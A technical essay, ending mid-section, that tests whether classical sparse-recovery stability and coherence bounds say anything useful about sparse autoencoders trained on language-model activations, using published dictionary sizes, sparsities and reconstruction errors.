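# Are sparse-recovery stability bounds vacuous at the scale of language-model sparse autoencoders?

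## What do stability theorems promise, and when is such a promise vacuous?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal state of a larger one. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The working assumption behind SAEs is that the model represents far more concepts than this vector has coordinates, that each concept has its own direction, and that only a few concepts are present at any one time. If so, every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and training an SAE is an attempt to learn that list.

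The network has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero, which leaves the code z, a long vector with few nonzero entries. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D, the dictionary, to produce an approximation of x. Each column of D is one direction, or atom, of length one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several ways of making the code sparse. A standard ReLU SAE replaces negative values with zero, and its training adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and drops the rest. In both designs, training adjusts encoder and decoder together to bring Dz close to x. (Both halves also have learned offsets, which change nothing below.) The resulting model of an activation vector is

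x = Dz + e

where x has d coordinates, D has m columns with m larger than d, z has at most k nonzero entries, and e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The support of z is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. The relative error ε is the length of e divided by the length of x, and its square is roughly the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a common yardstick for SAEs. In practice m runs from thousands to millions and k from tens to hundreds, and ε is seldom small.

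When a dictionary D has more atoms than coordinates, infinitely many vectors z solve x = Dz exactly. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that if the dictionary can also vary, any invertible matrix M turns one solution into another, with dictionary DM and code M⁻¹z. Only requiring the code to be sparse can single out an answer. Stability theorems from compressed sensing and dictionary learning, two branches of signal processing older than SAEs, establish when sparsity does so and how far the answer can move when the reconstruction is imperfect.

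### Three problems under one name

The literature uses "identifiability" for three different problems, and a theorem about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Sparse coding, the easiest problem to state, is the task of finding z from x when the dictionary is known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the uniqueness of z in this setting "code-level identifiability". Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) observed in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that even with a known dictionary, finding sparse representations is in general unstable under noise. They proved that it becomes stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

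In dictionary learning, D is also unknown. The atoms and codes can be recovered only up to order and scale, because one can always reorder the atoms, or double an atom and halve its coefficients. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, define stability with these changes allowed. A representation is stable if, for any chosen accuracy, there is a positive error threshold such that any dictionary and k-sparse codes that reconstruct the data within it match the original atoms and codes to that accuracy. The definition requires only that the threshold be positive, so it can be 10 per cent or one part in a trillion.

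The last problem is agreement between training runs, which can be measured without knowing a true dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train the same SAE from several random seeds and check whether the dictionaries and codes match after reordering atoms and flipping signs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if some numbers ε_D and ε_z bound the disagreement in the dictionaries and in the codes, respectively. Any SAE whose codes have bounded length satisfies this definition if the two numbers are large enough, so the definition is informative only when they are small.

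If two runs both recover the true dictionary, they must agree, but agreement doesn't prove that they recovered it, because both can make the same mistake. Agreement on the dictionary also doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct exactly as well as each other yet activate different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs.

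### Four measurements of a dictionary

A small example has three unit-length atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), so d = 2 and m = 3.

**Coherence** (μ) is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. The three pairs have cosines 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8.

**Spark** is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. No two of these atoms are parallel, but d₃ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, so the spark is 3. A code is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one when k is below half the spark, which covers k = 1 but not k = 2. Uniqueness does fail at k = 2, because the vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, 0.25d₂ + 1.25d₃ and, after rounding, −0.33d₁ + 1.67d₃. An SAE with non-negative coefficients excludes only the last, which leaves two perfect reconstructions with different supports.

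**The restricted isometry constant** (δ_s) comes from Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖v‖²

holds for every coefficient vector v with at most s nonzero entries. In words, it is the largest relative distortion of squared length on s-sparse codes. For two unit atoms with cosine c, the squared length of v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ is v₁² + v₂² + 2c·v₁v₂, which always lies between 1 − |c| and 1 + |c| times v₁² + v₂². The worst pair has c = 0.8, so δ₂ = 0.8.

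**The smallest singular value** (σ_min) over a given number of atoms is the smallest possible ratio of the length of a combination of that many atoms to the length of its coefficient vector. It measures only the lower bound in the isometry condition. For this dictionary, σ_min over two atoms is √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.447. Over all three it is zero, because 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂ − d₃ = 0.

If the spark exceeds s, σ_min over s atoms is positive but can be arbitrarily small. A restricted isometry constant δ_s below one guarantees that σ_min is at least √(1 − δ_s). Low coherence also gives a lower bound, but a much looser one as s grows.

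### The inequality behind most of the results

Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, both reconstruct x to relative error ε over the same dictionary. How different can they be?

The residuals x − Dz and x − Dz′ each have length at most ε‖x‖. Subtracting one from the other gives D(z′ − z), so by the triangle inequality ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2ε‖x‖. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, k from each code. Let σ_min be the smallest singular value over any 2k atoms. Then D cannot shrink the difference by more than that factor: ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≥ σ_min‖z − z′‖. Putting the two together,

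‖z − z′‖ ≤ (2ε / σ_min)·‖x‖.

The factor 2/σ_min is the stability constant. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, prove essentially this inequality, with one code as the truth behind a noisy signal and the other as an estimate. They note that the estimate may come from any method, even a lucky guess, if it is sparse enough and reconstructs the signal well enough. The inequality therefore applies to an SAE's encoder as well as to an optimiser. If ε is zero and σ_min is positive, the two codes are equal, which recovers the uniqueness results. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this one-line argument to show that features are recoverable from a language model's representations.

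The bound is exact in the three-atom dictionary with k = 1. Let x be the midpoint of d₁ and d₃, which has length 0.949. The codes "one unit of d₁" and "one unit of d₃" each miss x by 0.316, a relative error of 0.333. They differ by √2 ≈ 1.414, which equals the bound, 2 × 0.333 × 0.949 / 0.447. A better general bound would therefore need more information than k, ε and σ_min.

The table compares this dictionary with a second one, in which d₃ lies one degree away from d₁.

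| | d₃ = (0.8, 0.6) | d₃ one degree from d₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence μ | 0.8 | 0.9998 |
| Spark | 3 | 3 |
| δ₂ | 0.8 | 0.9998 |
| σ_min over two atoms | 0.447 | 0.0123 |
| Stability constant 2/σ_min | 4.47 | 162 |

Both dictionaries have the same spark, and both give unique codes at k = 1. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten conclude from their theorem that every decomposition inside the uniqueness range is also stable, meaning that the error in the code grows at most in proportion to the noise. This is true for both columns, but in the right-hand column the constant of proportionality is 162, so a reconstruction error of 1 per cent allows the code to move by 1.6 times the length of the input.

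Two training runs add a further term, because they end with two dictionaries. If D and D′ are the matched dictionaries, the same steps give

‖z − z′‖ ≤ (2ε‖x‖ + ‖(D′ − D)z′‖) / σ_min.

Any disagreement between the atoms therefore goes through the same division by σ_min as the reconstruction error.

### Three ways to be vacuous

A bound can be mathematically correct and still be worthless for a particular SAE. This happens in three ways.

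The conditions of a theorem may fail. At k = 2, the three-atom dictionary does not meet the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to it. Many of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so their failure does not prove that the codes are unstable. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten make this point about the coherence condition for recovering codes by linear programming, which may well succeed even when the condition fails.

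A stability promise can also be vacuous because nobody can check its conditions. In *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove that it is NP-hard to compute a matrix's spark, to compute its restricted isometry constants, or to certify that a proposed constant is valid. No polynomial-time method can do these things for every matrix unless P = NP. Some matrices may still be easy to check, but direct enumeration soon becomes infeasible as the dictionary and k grow. Song and colleagues test their theory on synthetic data with 16 atoms and k = 3, so there are 8,008 sets of 2k = 6 atoms to examine, which a laptop could do in moments. For the SAE that Nelson and colleagues train on Pythia-160M, a small language model, m = 4,096 and k = 40, so there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

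A single bad set of atoms refutes a spark or isometry condition, but a sample of good sets cannot establish one. Coherence is easy to compute because it involves only pairs, but it gives much weaker guarantees. In Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's example of 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, the spark guarantees uniqueness up to k = 250, while coherence guarantees recovery only up to k = 11. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which applies the classical theory to language-model embeddings, calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the single worst pair.

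In dictionary learning, the condition is even harder to check because it often concerns the true dictionary, which is unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem partly avoids this problem. It limits only the size of the rival dictionary, so one can treat the learned dictionary as the true one and test whether it meets the condition. They describe this as an effective procedure, but add that no efficient one is known in general.

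Finally, the conclusion may be trivial. Guessing that every coefficient is zero uses no information, and its error is the length of the true code, or 1 in relative terms. A bound of 1 or more on the relative error of a code is therefore no better than that guess. By Pythagoras, two codes of equal length with no atoms in common differ by √2 ≈ 1.41 times that length. For an SAE with non-negative coefficients, this is also the largest possible difference between two codes of equal length, so a bound above 1.41 does not exclude even complete disagreement.

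The inequality bounds the difference in multiples of ‖x‖, but the benchmark is in multiples of ‖z‖, so comparing them requires a conversion. The two lengths are equal when the active atoms are orthogonal and the reconstruction is exact, and they stay close when D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If we treat them as equal, the bound becomes trivial once ε reaches σ_min/2. That threshold is a relative error of 0.22 (an FVU of 5 per cent) for the first dictionary in the table and 0.006 (an FVU of about 0.004 per cent) for the second. Nelson and colleagues divide the disagreement between codes by the codes' mean length, so their measurements can be compared directly with these benchmarks.

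A bound on the error in a recovered atom is also vacuous if it is 1 or more. Garfinkle and Hillar let each recovered atom be rescaled before comparison, so any atom can be brought within distance 1 of any other by shrinking it almost to zero.

Learning theorists use "vacuous" in the same way, about bounds on how badly a trained model will perform on new data. Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, noted that many such bounds are numerically vacuous for deep networks, and obtained better ones by optimising the bound directly. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an example of a vacuous bound, an upper limit above 100 per cent on a classifier's error rate. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a random guess over the vocabulary as its benchmark. For the model Gemma-2B, that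 guess has a loss of 18.0 bits, so a bound of 13.6 bits counts as non-vacuous. That figure suggests the standard is low. A bound of 0.9 on the relative error of a code would also meet it, but would be of little use to someone who wanted to know which features were active.

### Why SAE researchers cite these theorems

SAE features would be more useful if they were unique. Someone who amplifies a feature to steer a model, or tracks one to monitor it, wants the feature to be a property of the model rather than an accident of one training run. Several groups have turned to the classical theorems to support the claim that features are unique.

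In the clearest case, Song and colleagues adapt a uniqueness theorem from dictionary learning and argue that it explains why TopK SAEs can learn consistent features. Their argument requires the SAE to have exactly k active atoms, reconstruct the data with zero error, and satisfy the spark condition. It also requires data that cover enough combinations of atoms. A TopK SAE meets the first condition by construction. Training is supposed to push the SAE towards the other two, but pushing towards zero error does not guarantee reaching it. The synthetic experiment supports the theory where it applies. In 8 dimensions with 16 true atoms and k = 3, the dictionaries of TopK SAEs matched the true one with a mean cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. But six atoms can easily be independent in that problem, which is far smaller than a language model.

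Other papers assume similar conditions. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that their ordered SAE recovers the true atoms in the right order if the spark exceeds twice the sparsity and the data are exactly sparse. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the identifiability of dictionary learning from a lower bound on the spark. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends classical dictionary identifiability to a nonlinear setting and assumes extreme sparsity.

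Peng and colleagues go furthest. They assume that the dictionary shrinks no 2k-sparse vector by more than a fixed factor γ, which is the σ_min condition, and that it reproduces the model's representations exactly. From these assumptions they derive a unique set of "atomic" features. They acknowledge that so strong a conclusion could count as evidence against the assumption. To avoid having to check the condition directly, they test its consequences, such as whether features of small SAEs reappear in larger ones. Passing such tests would make their account more believable, but it would not provide the value of γ needed to calculate a stability constant.

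*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes a more cautious view. It recommends that researchers present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features, since several decompositions may reconstruct equally well. Whether that caution is necessary depends on numbers that the theorems leave open. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who are more optimistic, calculate that nonlinear recovery of a million concepts with 100 active at once needs only about 920 dimensions, well below a typical width of 4,096. They get this figure from k·ln(m/k), which is 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 921. The result behind this formula holds for suitably random dictionaries and only up to a constant factor, which their calculation sets to one. Any factor above about 4.4 would push the requirement past 4,096.

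## How large are these dictionaries, and how much do they fail to reconstruct?

Calculating a stability theorem's bound for an SAE requires four numbers: the activation dimension d, the number of atoms m, the sparsity k and the relative error ε. Developers nearly always publish m but share the others less readily. Some companies keep d secret, and many papers show the reconstruction error only in a graph.

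### Published sizes

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled SAEs up to production language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the widest with 33,554,432 atoms. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million atoms, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens.

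Google DeepMind then released open suites of SAEs for its Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers Gemma 2 with more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity setting separately. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3, whose five models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Both suites use JumpReLU, an activation function that zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each atom.

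The table also includes two examples that I use in later calculations. The small one is the SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. The large one is hypothetical, with round numbers similar to those of the million-atom SAEs.

| Language model | Source | d | m | k | FVU | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (small case) | Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.166 (uncentred) | 0.41 |
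| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | 768 | up to about 2 million | 32 at that width | graph only | – |
| Gemma 2 | Lieberum and colleagues | about 3,400 for the 9B model (inferred) | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | varies; about 50 in one series | graph only | – |
| Gemma 3 | McDougall and colleagues | not stated | about 16,000 to 1 million | targets from 10 to 150 | graph only | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | undisclosed | 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 | under 300 on average | at most 0.35 | at most 0.59 |
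| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | undisclosed | 16 million | not stated | graph only | – |
| Large case | illustrative | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 50 | about 0.33 (extrapolated) | 0.57 |

The Gemma 2 dimension is an estimate based on storage size. Lieberum and colleagues report that 8 billion activation vectors from one site in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes (1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes) at 32-bit precision. At four bytes per coordinate, 8 billion vectors use 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bytes for each coordinate, so the vectors must have about 3,400 coordinates. The widest SAEs for that model therefore have about 300 atoms per dimension, compared with five in the small case and 244 in the large case.

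The m column includes dead atoms, which (almost) never activate and which occur in wide SAEs. Templeton and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. They found that 2 per cent of the atoms were dead in their narrowest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the widest, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live atoms. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7 per cent at 16 million atoms, partly by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Deleting a dead atom does not change any reconstruction, so it is fair to apply a theorem with m set to the live count.

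The bounds also depend on k, the number of nonzero entries in a code. A TopK SAE has a fixed k, but ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activate more atoms on some tokens than on others, and their developers report the average. If a theorem requires every code to have at most k nonzero entries, k must be the maximum, which is larger. Using the average understates k and makes the theorem's guarantee look better than it is.

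### From unexplained variance to relative error

Since FVU is roughly ε squared, an FVU of 0.17 gives a relative error of √0.17 ≈ 0.41. An SAE that explains 83 per cent of the variance therefore leaves a residual about 41 per cent as long as the original vector. If the residual is at right angles to the reconstruction, the reconstruction points about 24 degrees away from the original. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report at least 65 per cent of variance explained, so the relative error could be as high as √0.35 ≈ 0.59. Reducing ε to 0.1 would require an SAE that explains 99 per cent of the variance.

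The accuracy of this conversion depends on the error figure used, and developers calculate that figure in different ways. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovery bounds that seem to conflict often differ only in their assumptions, including how much reconstruction error they permit. Comparing an SAE with a bound requires the same attention to assumptions.

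Strictly, FVU is the squared residual divided by the variance, which is the error of always predicting the dataset's mean activation. Lieberum and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both compute it this way. Nelson and colleagues instead scale every input to length one and report a squared residual of 0.166, without mentioning a division by the variance. Their figure is therefore the squared error relative to the input's squared length. If the mean vector accounts for a share s of the average squared length, dividing their figure by 1 − s converts it to FVU. With s = 0.3, for example, 0.166 becomes 0.24 and ε rises from 0.41 to 0.49.

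The centred figure is usually better for a stability bound. An SAE's learned offset typically absorbs much of the mean, so the atoms only have to reconstruct the remainder, and the code's length reflects that remainder. Since the mean's share in the small case is unknown, 0.41 is best read as optimistic.

Pooled error is the total squared residual over all tokens divided by the total squared length of their activations, while per-token error is the average of the ratios computed for each token. The two can differ a lot because long vectors dominate the pooled error. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token of a context has an activation more than ten times as long as the others and is unusually easy to reconstruct. Suppose a context has 64 tokens, with a first activation of length 10 and the rest of length 1. The first has a squared length of 100, and the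 others total 63. If the SAE reconstructs the first perfectly and has a squared relative error of 0.30 on every other token, the per-token average is 0.295, but the pooled error is 0.116.

Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling each vector to length one. The Gemma Scope teams divide all vectors by the same constant, which preserves their relative lengths, but leave out the special token at the start of each text.

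Some authors do not square the error. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, train their SAE on the length of the residual divided by the length of the input. An error of 0.41 on their scale equals 0.17 on the scale Nelson and colleagues use.

These figures are all averages, but a worst-case theorem needs an error limit that holds for every input it covers. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens of a text. In the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer, the loss keeps rising before it levels off. An average over whole texts is therefore lower than the loss on later tokens, which make up most of a long document.

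Developers also report how well the language model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. On a common scale where removing the activation scores 0 per cent and leaving it intact scores 100, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2 per cent. Yet the same substitution raises GPT-4's prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Neither number can be used as ε, because a stability bound depends on the length of the residual, not on its effect on later layers.

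### What more atoms buy

Wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same sparsity, and denser codes reconstruct better at the same width. Both Gemma Scope teams see this pattern. Gao and colleagues went further and fitted a formula to TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4. In the notation used here, it is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. At fixed k it is a power law in m with exponent −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), or about −0.18 when k = 50, so doubling the number of atoms reduces it by about 12 per cent. The second term does not depend on m and is, according to the fit, the error that would remain however many atoms one added.

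Evaluating the formula gives the following values of FVU. The row for a billion atoms lies far beyond any SAE they trained.

| m | k = 32 | k = 50 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| floor | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

At k = 50, going from a million atoms to an unlimited number lowers FVU from 0.33 to 0.19, which is a drop in relative error from 0.57 to 0.44. Raising k also lowers the error, but the formula holds only while k is small compared with d, and the stability theorems become harder to satisfy as k grows.

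The improvement also takes much more compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as m to the power 0.65. If compute is proportional to atoms times tokens, as Templeton and colleagues assume when planning their training runs, then a dictionary with 16 times as many atoms takes about 16^1.65 ≈ 97 times as much compute to train. At k = 50, the larger dictionary lowers FVU from 0.33 to 0.27. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-atom SAE to convergence, so the formula probably underestimates that SAE's FVU.

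*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar slopes for embeddings of scientific abstracts. The error for these embeddings falls as a power of m, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 that increase with k. The formula for GPT-4 gives exponents of 0.13 at k = 16 and 0.19 at k = 64. The agreement is only rough evidence, because the fit for embeddings has no floor term.

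### Is the floor real?

The fitted floor on reconstruction error is not a strict limit. With enough atoms, one could place a direction next to every possible activation and reconstruct everything almost perfectly with k = 1. Gao and colleagues make this point and say they did not expect to need a floor, but they kept it because it made the fit substantially better.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured part resembles random noise. To test SAEs on noise, they trained some on 768-dimensional Gaussian data with k = 32. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many atoms at an exponent of 0.26, but 2²⁵, or roughly 33 million, times as many at 0.04. Error that falls this slowly is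 indistinguishable from a constant error floor at any width that someone could train.

Some of the error is unrelated to the number of atoms. Gao and colleagues kept the chosen atoms fixed, re-optimised their coefficients, and noticeably improved the reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues show this more clearly with noiseless synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. A standard TopK SAE left a squared error of 0.447. Allowing negative coefficients, which the synthetic codes contained, reduced it to 0.318. Adding a penalty on overlapping atoms and an encoder that refines its output over five steps reduced it to 0.001.

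So a large residual does not prove that the data are noisy. But the same changes helped far less on real activations. On Pythia-160M, the version with the multistep encoder had a reconstruction error of 0.148, against 0.166 for the standard TopK SAE. That lowers ε from 0.41 to 0.38, still far from the exact reconstruction that the uniqueness theorems assume. A better encoder of this kind does not remove the rest of the residual, whose structure matters for average-case guarantees.

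### The small case and the large case

The small case has the advantage that a single paper supplies all four inputs. Nelson and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and 512 million training tokens, an eighth as many as for the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. Their dictionary is a quarter as wide as those SAEs. However, their k of 40 is typical, and it is 5.2 per cent of d, compared with 1.2 per cent in the large case.

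That difference helps to explain why the small case, with only 4,096 atoms, already has a lower error (0.166) than the floor for GPT-4 at k = 50 (0.19). Forty atoms cover a larger share of a 768-dimensional space than of a bigger one. Gao and colleagues also found that, at fixed k, activations from larger language models need more atoms to reach the same error. The 0.166 is also uncentred. The 0.19 floor is therefore specific to GPT-4 and should not be assumed for other models.

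The same goes for the error in the large case. That case has the same width as the narrowest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE and the widest Gemma ones, a dimension slightly above that of Gemma 2 9B, and a k that is one of the targets in Gemma Scope 2. The FVU of 0.33 comes from the GPT-4 formula at m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, and an SAE trained on a smaller language model might well have a lower FVU. A reasonable range is from 0.19, the GPT-4 floor, to 0.35, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues report for Claude 3 Sonnet, which corresponds to a relative error of 0.44 to 0.59.

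## Do coherence conditions hold at these sizes?

The coherence condition is the easiest of the classical conditions to test on an SAE's decoder. Coherence (μ) is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms.

### From coherence to sparsity

In a dictionary with coherence μ, a code with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, suppose that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries each reconstruct x exactly. Their difference v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Dv = 0. Let v_j be the entry of v with the largest absolute value, and take the inner product of Dv with the atom d_j. That atom has length one, so it contributes v_j. At most 2k − 1 other atoms contribute, each by at most μ|v_j| in absolute value. The total is zero, so these contributions must cancel v_j, which requires (2k − 1)μ to be at least 1. Below the threshold it is less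 than 1, so there is no second code.

Donoho and colleagues showed that the same condition also gives stability. Any 2k atoms have a smallest singular value of at least √(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which is positive exactly when k is below the threshold, though the resulting error bound could still be large. This result applies to an exhaustive search for the sparsest code, which nobody can run at scale. For ℓ1 minimisation, a practical substitute that finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, they proved stability only when k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, half the earlier threshold.

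An SAE's encoder is simpler than either method, because it computes all its scores in one step and keeps the largest. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), the origin of the TopK design, already tied the success of that step to low coherence. If the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary, the reconstruction is exact and the coefficients are positive, then an active atom scores at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max, where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients. An inactive atom scores at most kμz_max. The encoder is therefore sure to choose the right atoms if z_min/z_max is greater than (2k − 1)μ. This is the uniqueness threshold again when all the coefficients are equal, but μ has to be ten times lower when the largest is ten times the smallest.

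For k = 40, the uniqueness condition requires every pair of atoms to have an absolute cosine below 1/79, or 0.0127. For k = 50, the limit is 1/99, or 0.0101.

### The best any dictionary could do

No choice of atoms can make all the cosines that small when m is much larger than d. The matrix of all inner products, DᵀD, has m ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. That sum is also the sum of all the squared cosines, including each atom's cosine of 1 with itself. Removing those m ones and averaging over the remaining m(m − 1) entries gives the Welch bound:

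μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

In the small case, d = 768 and m = 4,096, so μ is at least 0.0325 and the uniqueness condition can hold only for k ≤ 15, but the SAE uses k = 40. In the large case, d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, so μ is at least 0.0156 and the condition can hold only for k ≤ 32, but the SAE uses k = 50. These limits apply to every dictionary of those sizes, regardless of how it was trained.

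For very wide dictionaries there is a stronger version. Miller and colleagues quote a general form of the bound that averages higher powers of the cosines. Using fourth powers, and again removing each atom's cosine with itself, gives

μ⁴ ≥ (2m/(d(d + 1)) − 1) / (m − 1).

The right-hand side becomes positive once m passes about d²/2, and the result overtakes the ordinary Welch bound at about d². For d = 4,096 these widths are 8.4 million and 16.8 million. With 33,554,432 atoms, the width of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, μ is at least 0.0173 and the limit falls from 32 to 29. (The dimension of 4,096 is only illustrative here. If one counts just the 11.7 million live atoms, the limit returns to 32.)

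The next table applies the stronger of the two bounds to several published SAEs and dictionaries. In one of them, *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) sets k to about a tenth of d and m to 16 times d. The last two columns give the largest k that an ideal dictionary of that size could guarantee.

| Dictionary | d | m | k in use | Unique sparsest code | Stable ℓ1 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
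| Small case (Nelson and colleagues) | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-2 small (Gao and colleagues) | 768 | about 2 million | 32 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Valentin and colleagues) | 2,304 | 16,384 | 20, 40 or 80 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Zhu and colleagues) | 2,304 | 36,864 | 230 | 25 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Miller and colleagues) | 2,304 | 65,536 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Large case | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 32 | 16 |
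| Large case, widened | 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 50 | 29 | 14 |

Only the dictionaries with k = 20 are within the uniqueness limit, and none is within the limit for ℓ1 recovery. With 16 atoms per dimension, k = d/10 violates the uniqueness condition whenever d is above about 36.

Valentin and colleagues derive that the guaranteed sparsity grows with √d and conclude that the large dimension of language-model activations helps. It does, but doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the uniqueness condition requires d to be greater than (2k − 1)². For k = 50, that is about 9,800 dimensions (9,700 with exactly a million atoms), which a very large model could plausibly have. For k = 300, the upper end of what Templeton and colleagues report for Claude 3 Sonnet, it is about 359,000. The small case would need at least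 2,474 dimensions for its 4,096 atoms, more than three times as many as it has.

This is consistent with the common argument that models can store many features because the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses that fact, which follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to justify including near-orthogonality in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis. It requires that no absolute cosine exceed some small ε (a limit on cosines, not the relative error). The exponent depends on this tolerance. For random directions, a standard counting argument allows roughly exp(dε²/4) of them, which is about 28,000 when d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. Uniqueness at k = 50 involves a sum over 99 directions and requires ε = 1/99, which lowers the exponent to 0.1, so the argument yields only about one direction.

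### Random dictionaries

The Welch bound is an average, and a dictionary meets it only if every pair of atoms has the same absolute cosine. Donoho and colleagues mention overcomplete dictionaries built from algebraic codes that have low coherence, but there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find such an arrangement. A dictionary of random directions is a more realistic benchmark, and its largest cosine is much higher.

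The cosine between two random directions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. In the small case, the standard deviation is 0.036 and there are 8.4 million pairs. The most extreme of 8.4 million normal draws is typically about 5.3 standard deviations from zero, which gives a coherence of about 0.19 and a guarantee up to k = 3. In the large case, the standard deviation is 0.0156 and there are 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. The most extreme cosine is about seven standard deviations from zero, which gives a coherence of about 0.11 and a guarantee up to k = 4 or 5, depending on the draw. For ℓ1 recovery, the limits are k = 1 in the small case and k = 2 in the large case.

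If a trained dictionary's directions were as spread out as random ones, the coherence condition would guarantee unique codes only for inputs with a few active features.

### Trained dictionaries

Real dictionaries are less well spread than that. A single pair of atoms with an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more reduces the uniqueness guarantee to k = 1 and removes the ℓ1 guarantee. Trained SAEs contain two kinds of pairs with absolute cosines far above 1/3.

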